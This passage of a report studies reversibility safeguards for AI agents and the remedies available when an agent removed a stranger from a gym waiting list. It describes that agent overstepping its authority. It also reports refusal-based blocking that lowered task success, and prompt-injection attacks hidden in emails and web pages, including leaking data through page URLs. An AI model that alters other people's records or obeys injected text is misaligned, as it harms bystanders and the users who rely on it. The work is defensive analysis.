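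While a seat is on hold, other customers can't find it and may buy tickets elsewhere. An agent comparing ten restaurants could hold a table at all of them, and if many agents did so, a half-empty restaurant would look full. Short time limits and a cap on holds per customer would help, though short limits also give a busy user less time to decide.

The same idea works for cancellations. A gym could mark a waiting-list entry as cancelled but keep its position for ten minutes before moving anyone up. If the cancellation was a mistake, the member would return to the same place, and nobody else would have lost anything they had been promised. The drawback is that a free place might stay empty for ten minutes longer, which matters little unless the class is about to start.

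A dry run previews an action without making the change. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that previews file edits, and it left the files unchanged. For a booking, a useful dry run has to apply the service's real rules, including the authorisation check, and stop before committing the booking. An agent can't create this from outside the service. It can show the user the request it plans to send, but only the server can determine whether that request would be accepted. Even a proper dry run can go out of date, because someone may take the last seat before the agent sends the real request.

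### Asking first, according to reversibility

When none of these is available, the remaining safeguard is to stop and ask, or to refuse. *POLAR* looks for a way to reverse each change before it is made, and refuses the change if it finds no good one. On simulated airline requests, this raised average scores (out of 1) by between 0.11 and 0.18 for the four weaker models but lowered them by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two stronger ones. On the same requests, all six models did better with *POLAR* than with a method in which another language model judged each call.

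In the retail tests, refusing actions lowered performance. The score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. *POLAR* blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered goods and 103 of its attempts to exchange them.

*POLAR* has a setting that asks the customer for consent, but the paper withholds the comparison for that setting because its stored records conflicted. The system recognises consent by searching for words such as "yes", a method the paper did not test.

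Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often an agent would have to ask for approval. They took recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of simulated tasks and counted the calls that would have needed approval under different rules. Of these runs, 1,209 contained no attack. In others, an email or web page contained hidden text meant to take control of the agent. In 29 of those, the attack succeeded and the researchers could tell which action carried it out.

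| When to ask | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before anything that writes or changes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| According to reversibility | 1,904 | 29 |
| According to reversibility, with saved copies of private files | 1,903 | 29 |
| According to reversibility, treating web pages as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

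Sorting actions by reversibility produced nine more approval requests than a plain rule that paused before every change. This is disappointing for the idea that people could approve only the few actions that matter. The reversibility rule required approval for compensable actions as well as irreversible ones, and most changes in simulated airlines, shops and banks fall into one class or the other. Saved copies should let an agent edit files freely, but they removed only one request because the ordinary runs included only one eligible file edit.

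Waghmare and Sufi's rule did catch 11 more attacks, but only because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak. An attacker can make an agent leak private data by getting it to open a page whose address contains the data, so the rule required confirmation before the agent opened a page if it had already read something. When Waghmare and Sufi treated opening web pages as ordinary reading, the advantage disappeared.

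The rule triggered an average of about 1.6 approval requests per run. It would have interrupted about 85% of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had succeeded. Someone who gave an agent 20 such errands a day would face about 31 requests, nearly all for things they wanted done. People who click "yes" that often are unlikely to study each request, so they may approve one that cancels a stranger's place.

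A spending limit could remove many of the approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme lets a user approve a budget for compensable actions in advance, though the replay didn't include one. A user might let an agent make any booking it can cancel for less than $20, and be asked only about the rest. This protects the user's money well enough, but it doesn't protect other people, since cancelling someone else's place may cost the user nothing. An agent should therefore ask before changing another person's record, whatever the cost.

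The replay can't show whether people would have answered the requests sensibly, or what the agents would have done after a refusal. Its results also depend on the labels. Waghmare and Sufi reduce this danger by treating an unknown tool as irreversible and by requiring proof that a copy exists before relying on it. In their file tests, the system withheld the edit whenever the copy was unavailable.

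### What a developer can add without the service's help

These safeguards differ in how much a developer can do alone. The table separates the developer's part from what the airline, shop or gym has to provide.

| Safeguard | What the agent's developer can do | What the service has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | Copy any data that the agent can read | Permission to write it back |
| Compensation | Log each action and look for its counterpart | An operation that cancels or reinstates |
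| Delayed sending | Keep messages in an outbox | Nothing, until the message has gone |
| Soft deletion | Choose the bin over permanent deletion | A bin that the API can't bypass |
| Temporary hold | Request one and remind the user to confirm | A place set aside, with a time limit |
| Dry run | Show the user the planned request | A test against the real rules without a commit |
| Approval | Pause and explain the action | Accurate information about who else it affects |

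A developer can do a good deal to protect a person's own files and messages, because *AgentRewind* and the outbox need no help from anyone else. For a place in a queue, the developer can do little except prevent the mistake, by having the agent ask before it changes another person's entry.

Services could easily add the label that *RAC* proposes for naming a tool's reverse, and it would replace some of the guessing about which tool undoes another. But the label wouldn't guarantee that a service permits the reversal or that it restores the original state. A gym could correctly label "join waiting list" as the reverse of "leave waiting list" and still refuse the agent's request, or accept it and put the member at the end of the list.

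A better system would accept an action and grant permission to reverse that action alone. When the gym's server accepted the cancellation, it could have returned a code, valid for ten minutes, that worked only to put that entry back where it had been. The server would then only have to let an account reverse its own cancellation, without letting customers enrol strangers or choose anyone's position in the queue.

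## Law and institutional practice: restoring a person who lost their place

If a gym let users reverse cancellations made from their accounts, they could restore a stranger's waiting list entry that had been cancelled that way. How much that helps the stranger depends on what everyone else has done in the meantime. Airlines, the US transplant system and stock exchanges have rules for correcting mistakes that affect several people, and a small booking service could copy some of those rules.

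### Why a place in a queue is hard to give back

Suppose A, B, C and D are waiting, in that order, for a full gym class in which two places will come free. A and B would get them, but an agent acting for D removes A from the waiting list. The table shows how the outcome depends on when the gym puts A back at the top.

| When the gym reinstates A | List just afterwards | Who gets the two places |
|---|---|---|
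| Before the first place opens | A, B, C, D | A and B |
| After B has taken the first place | A, C, D | B and A |
| After B and C have taken both | A, D | B and C |

If the gym reinstates A before the first place opens, everything is restored. After B has taken the first place, a reinstated A can still get the second, so the same two people attend the class as would have anyway. Once C has taken the second place, reinstatement only puts A at the head of the list for a full class, and the gym can admit A only by removing C or adding a place. If A instead rejoins at the back, as the gym agent said the stranger would have to, A doesn't get a place at any of these stages.

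D's agent caused the mistake, but C benefited from it. D moved up the list but still didn't get into the class. If only one place had opened, B would have benefited, and if three had opened, D would have. The person who benefits may therefore have had nothing to do with the mistake and may not know about it.

D's agent can do little to help. It has no authority over A's record, and it may not know who A is if the booking service shows it only an entry number. The service has good privacy reasons to withhold A's name and phone number, so the agent can't tell A what happened. A may assume that the software failed, or that they cancelled by accident, and give up on the class. D or the agent can ask the gym to pass on a message, but the gym has to act before the places are taken.

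### What the gym could offer

The simplest remedy is to reinstate A with A's original joining time. If the software sorts the list by joining time, A goes back ahead of everyone who joined later, and nobody who has joined since the mistake loses their entry. Restoring the time is safer than restoring a position number. Suppose A had been third and one of the two people ahead has since dropped out. Returning A to third place would put A behind someone who joined later, while the original time would correctly make A second.

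If both places have gone, the same step gives A priority for the next one to open in the same class. Nobody would be worse off than without the mistake, because A, B and C would have had the first three places anyway. Giving A priority for next week's class is less fair, because that class has its own waiting list and someone on it would be pushed back by a mistake that had nothing to do with them.

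Adding a place avoids choosing between A and C. A yoga teacher may be able to fit in one more mat, but a Pilates studio with twelve machines can't take a thirteenth person. The gym could also offer a free class to someone willing to give up their place, which would let A in without forcing anybody out.

D should give up any advantage, but this may not help A. With two openings, D has no place to give up. If three places had opened, B, C and D would have attended instead of A, B and C, and D could have corrected the mistake completely by giving up the place, provided that the gym offered it to A.

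Money can help once the class is over, though the right amount is hard to work out. Suppose the class costs $25, A would have paid up to $40, and being first on the list gave A an 80% chance of getting in. A kept the $25, so A lost an 80% chance of being $15 better off, which is worth $12. Only A knows how much A would have paid, so a fixed credit or a free class is more practical than a calculation.

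An apology takes little effort, and it can give A the explanation they need to ask for anything else. In the gym case, the only known apology went to Bird, who had moved up the list.

### Passengers denied boarding

Airlines often sell more tickets than a plane has seats, expecting some passengers not to turn up. If too many passengers turn up, US rules require the airline to ask for volunteers to give up their seats before it denies anyone boarding. The airline can offer volunteers whatever compensation it likes.

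For passengers it turns away against their will, the federal regulations set minimum payments. According to eCFR's *Amount of denied boarding compensation for passengers denied boarding involuntarily*, the version current in August 2026, the amount on a domestic flight depends on how late the replacement flight should arrive:

- up to one hour late, the airline owes nothing;
- between one and two hours late, it owes 200% of the one-way fare, or $1,075 if that is less;
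- later than that, it owes 400% of the fare, or $2,150 if that is less.

A passenger who paid $300 for a domestic flight, was bumped, and will arrive 90 minutes late gets at least $600. If the delay is three hours, the minimum is $1,200. On international flights from the US, the lower minimum still applies at three hours, because it covers delays of up to four hours. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) raised the caps on these two minimums from $775 and $1,550, effective January 2025.

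The airline must also give the passenger a written explanation immediately. Under eCFR's *Written explanation of denied boarding compensation and boarding priorities*, it must normally pay by cash or cheque at the airport on the same day. The passenger can refuse the money and sue instead.

Compensation under the formula doesn't depend on why the passenger was travelling. Someone who misses a wedding gets the same amount as someone who misses an afternoon at home, if their fares and delays match. This is crude, but it lets staff settle the matter at the gate without judging how much each person has lost.

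Even if the rule had applied to gyms, it would not have helped the stranger, because it requires payment only to people with confirmed reservations, not to those on standby. The case for making an airline pay is also stronger, because the airline chose to oversell the flight and profits from doing so. A gym whose software let one customer remove another may have been careless, but it gained nothing from the mistake.

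### Waiting time for a kidney

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the US national transplant waiting list. A kidney patient's priority depends partly on waiting time, along with factors such as how well the donor's organ matches. Because money can't make up for a lost chance of a transplant, the system restores the waiting time patients have lost.

Under the policies of OPTN (2024), a hospital that takes a patient off the transplant waiting list for any reason except transplant or death must tell the patient in writing within 10 business days. If the removal was an error, the hospital can apply to restore the waiting time the patient had built up and any time lost through the error. Someone who had waited three years and then spent four months off the list by mistake would return with three years and four months. If the same patient had come off for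 medical reasons and later returned, they would get back only the three years.

A doctor signs the application, OPTN makes the change as soon as the application is complete, and a committee is notified afterwards. The OPTN form also has the hospital explain what it has done to prevent the error from happening again. OPTN's *Policies*, which lists amendments up to November 2025, shows no change to these provisions since the 2024 edition.

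OPTN has also restored waiting time on a much larger scale. For years, laboratories used a formula with a racial adjustment that overestimated kidney function in Black patients, which delayed their referral for transplants. Since January 2023, hospitals have had to search old records for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the adjustment. According to SRTR (2024), these patients' waiting time is then backdated to the qualifying test result.

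The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 21,000 patients had gained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings after the change, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly.

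L. Ebony Boulware, a doctor who was not involved in the study, wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races, which goes slightly further than the evidence. Black patients make up about 30% of the list. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, their gain would have meant about 2.3 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for everyone else, a difference that may be too small to detect. The overall transplant rate was rising at the time, which would have partly offset any loss. The policy seems justified even if other patients lost a little, because the old formula had given them an advantage they should never have had, as with C in the queue example.

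Restoring waiting time depends on records, and one Chicago hospital could not find them for many of its patients. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) followed 274 patients at the hospital whom the national list had identified as candidates for a correction.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| Hospital lacked the test results it needed | 104 |
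| Had already left the list | 26 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Even an institution with the authority to correct the list and a legal duty to try restored time to only about 40% of these patients. A gym has an easier job, because it needs only the time at which someone joined its list. But if its software erases that time when it deletes an entry, the gym may be unable to restore the person's place.

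### Cancelling a mistaken trade

Stock exchanges sometimes take a completed trade away from someone who did nothing wrong. Under the *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, a US exchange, a firm that has made an obvious error in, for example, the price or number of shares has 30 minutes to request a review. The exchange notifies the other side, generally within another 30 minutes. An official then decides, usually within 30 minutes of the request, and can void the trade. Either side can appeal to a panel, but a side that appeals and loses pays $500.

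The exchange cancels a mistaken trade only if the price was far enough off. For a share that last sold at $20, a purchase outside regular hours has to be at least 20% above that price, so a buyer who mistakenly paid $24 could get the trade cancelled, but one who paid $23 could not.

Cancelling a trade can cause trouble for people who have already acted on it. A sale at a false price may trigger other automatic orders, or lead an investor to buy something else as a hedge. Gary DeWaal, a lawyer quoted by The Edge Singapore, warned that investors can end up with later positions that make no sense once the original trade is cancelled. Short deadlines for cancelling trades limit this problem. FINRA's *Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the equivalent rule for trades made outside exchanges, also prevents officials from cancelling a series of trades based on the same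 false information once those trades have settled, meaning the shares and money have changed hands.

US exchanges now rely mostly on prevention. During regular hours, price bands normally stop trades that are too far from recent prices. Texas Stock Exchange's July 2026 notice, *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules*, says the bands have largely eliminated reviews while they are in effect, and that the exchange's rule matches those of other US exchanges. The equivalent at a gym would be the missing permission check on cancellations.

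Exchange members know about the cancellation rule before they trade, so an innocent buyer has less reason to feel cheated when the exchange applies it. A gym could adopt a similar term, letting it withdraw a place it offered because of an error, up to two hours before the class. Without such a term, C could reasonably object to losing a place the gym had offered and C had accepted.

### What a small booking service lacks

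| Institution | Records | Authority | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline | Reservation, fare and arrival times | Can pay or rebook the passenger | Written explanation immediately |
| US transplant system | Registration dates and test results | OPTN can change waiting time | Letter within 10 business days of removal |
| US stock exchange | Time, price and parties for each trade | An official can void the trade | Notice to the other side, generally within 30 minutes |
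| Small gym | Perhaps a joining time, if the software keeps it | Staff may be able to edit the list, but perhaps not a joining time | No comparably specific rule |

The gym lacks authority partly for technical reasons. If it rents its booking software, its staff may be able to add A to the bottom of the waiting list but have to ask the supplier to restore A's original joining time. Staff also need a rule for when somebody else has already accepted the place. An employee who has to make up a rule ten minutes before a class will probably let C keep the place, because only C is at the desk.

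### Who owes the repair

The agent can't owe A anything. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, pointed out that only a legal person can be liable and that software is not one. A could instead seek a remedy from the user, the agent's developer, the company that provides the model, the gym or the gym's software supplier. The law on how to divide responsibility among them is largely unsettled.

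Several news outlets described the gym incident as a hack, but criminal law would be an awkward way for A to get a remedy. The February 2026 edition of Australia's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026) makes it an offence to modify computer data without authority in a way that impairs it, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

A prosecutor could probably prove some elements of this offence. Removing data counts as modifying it, according to *Cybercrime Series*, a guide to the offences, and D was not entitled to remove A's entry. Under the *Cybercrime Act 2001*, which created the offence, a person causes a modification if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and asking an agent to move you up a waiting list might meet that test.

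Proving knowledge is a bigger obstacle. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 308D Crimes Act 1900* explains that the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused knew the modification was unauthorised and was at least reckless about whether it would impair the data. Someone who asked only whether they could move up, and learned about the cancellation afterwards, probably lacked that knowledge. IBTimes UK suggested that if the knowledge existed anywhere, it was in the program. But nobody can prosecute a program, and a court would probably not attribute any such knowledge to its user.

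The position would change if D then asked the agent to do the same for next week's class, because D would now know what the agent was going to do and that it had no permission.

A lesser offence covers unauthorised access to restricted data, or modification of it. It also requires knowledge, and carries up to two years in prison. The data must be protected by some form of access control, so the missing check on cancellations could give D another defence, although a prosecutor might answer that members had to log in.

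Civil claims don't usually require proof of that kind of knowledge. Mallesons, an Australian law firm, advises that organisations will often be liable for what their AI agents do, under consumer, contract, privacy or negligence law. The advice mainly concerns businesses that use agents to deal with customers. D is a private person who wanted a gym class and has no contract with A. A could claim that D was negligent, but would have to show that D owed A a duty of care. Courts are also more cautious about purely financial losses than about injuries or damaged property.

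The agent's developer and the model provider have even less connection with A. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but A never accepted one. A would still have to prove that the developer or provider failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Each could blame the other, or the gym's missing permission check. As more cases become public, it will be harder for either to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent removing a stranger from a list.

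A's best claim is probably against the gym. A is its customer, and Australian consumer law requires businesses to provide services with due care and skill. Booking software that lets one member cancel another's entry arguably does not meet that standard. The gym could then try to recover its costs from the software supplier, if their contract allows it.

It makes sense to separate restoring the place from paying for the mistake. The gym should restore A immediately, because it controls the list and A's chances fall with every place that opens. The gym, D and the supplier can argue about the cost later. D should at least report the cancellation to the gym as soon as they learn of it, with the entry number and time. This takes a few minutes, and D may be the only person who knows anything went wrong.

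None of this settles whether the gym can take the place back from C. The law of restitution deals with gains that people should not keep, and it can apply to someone who did nothing wrong. For example, a person who receives a bank transfer meant for somebody else generally has to return it. But the law protects recipients who have changed their position in good faith because of what they received.

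Australia's High Court applied this protection in 2014, in *Australian Financial Services and Leasing v Hills Industries*. A fraudster had persuaded a finance company to pay Hills for equipment that didn't exist. Hills believed the money repaid a debt that the fraudster's company owed, so it gave up chances to collect that debt. The court let Hills keep the money.

C could make a similar argument after turning down another class or paying a babysitter. A's claim might fail before C needs that argument, because it isn't obvious that C received the position on the waiting list from A. If C has only just received the gym's message and hasn't acted on it, returning to the list would cause little more than disappointment. A gym could sensibly allow the change to be reversed until C acts on the message. D has less protection, because someone who keeps a benefit after learning of the mistake can't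 claim to have relied on it in good faith.

### When the loss is small

All this may seem excessive for a missed $25 gym class, since half an hour of staff time investigating it could cost about as much. The larger institutions ignore small losses too. Airlines owe nothing for a delay of less than an hour, and exchanges let modest pricing errors stand.

A duty to notify can also have unwanted effects. OPTN's *Require Patient Notification for Waitlist Status Changes* (2025) proposed requiring hospitals to tell patients whenever they became temporarily unable to receive organ offers, or able to receive them again. Patient groups strongly supported the proposal, as did many transplant professionals. But some feared that hospitals would avoid the paperwork by leaving patients active on the official list while privately declining offers for them. Others pointed out that a letter could be out of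 date before it arrived. One hospital that already sent such notices found that patients often remained unaware of their status. If these problems arise even when a patient's life is at stake, a gym is unlikely to follow an elaborate procedure for notifying people about their places in a yoga class.

Small losses can add up. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) warned that billions of agents could soon be acting for people, multiplying the consequences of every loophole they learn to exploit. That is a forecast, and nobody has measured how often agents displace strangers. But if agents made ten million bookings a day and only one in 100,000 displaced somebody else, 36,500 people a year would lose a place. Hardly any would lose enough to justify a complaint, so the companies responsible would have little reason to fix the fault.

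The number of cases is a reason to make the remedy cheap and automatic rather than review each case individually. A software supplier could keep the original joining time for every cancelled entry and immediately send the member a message with a link to reclaim the place. The supplier would need to build this only once for all the gyms it serves. Staff would need to step in only when the places had already gone, and a member who had meant to cancel could ignore the message.
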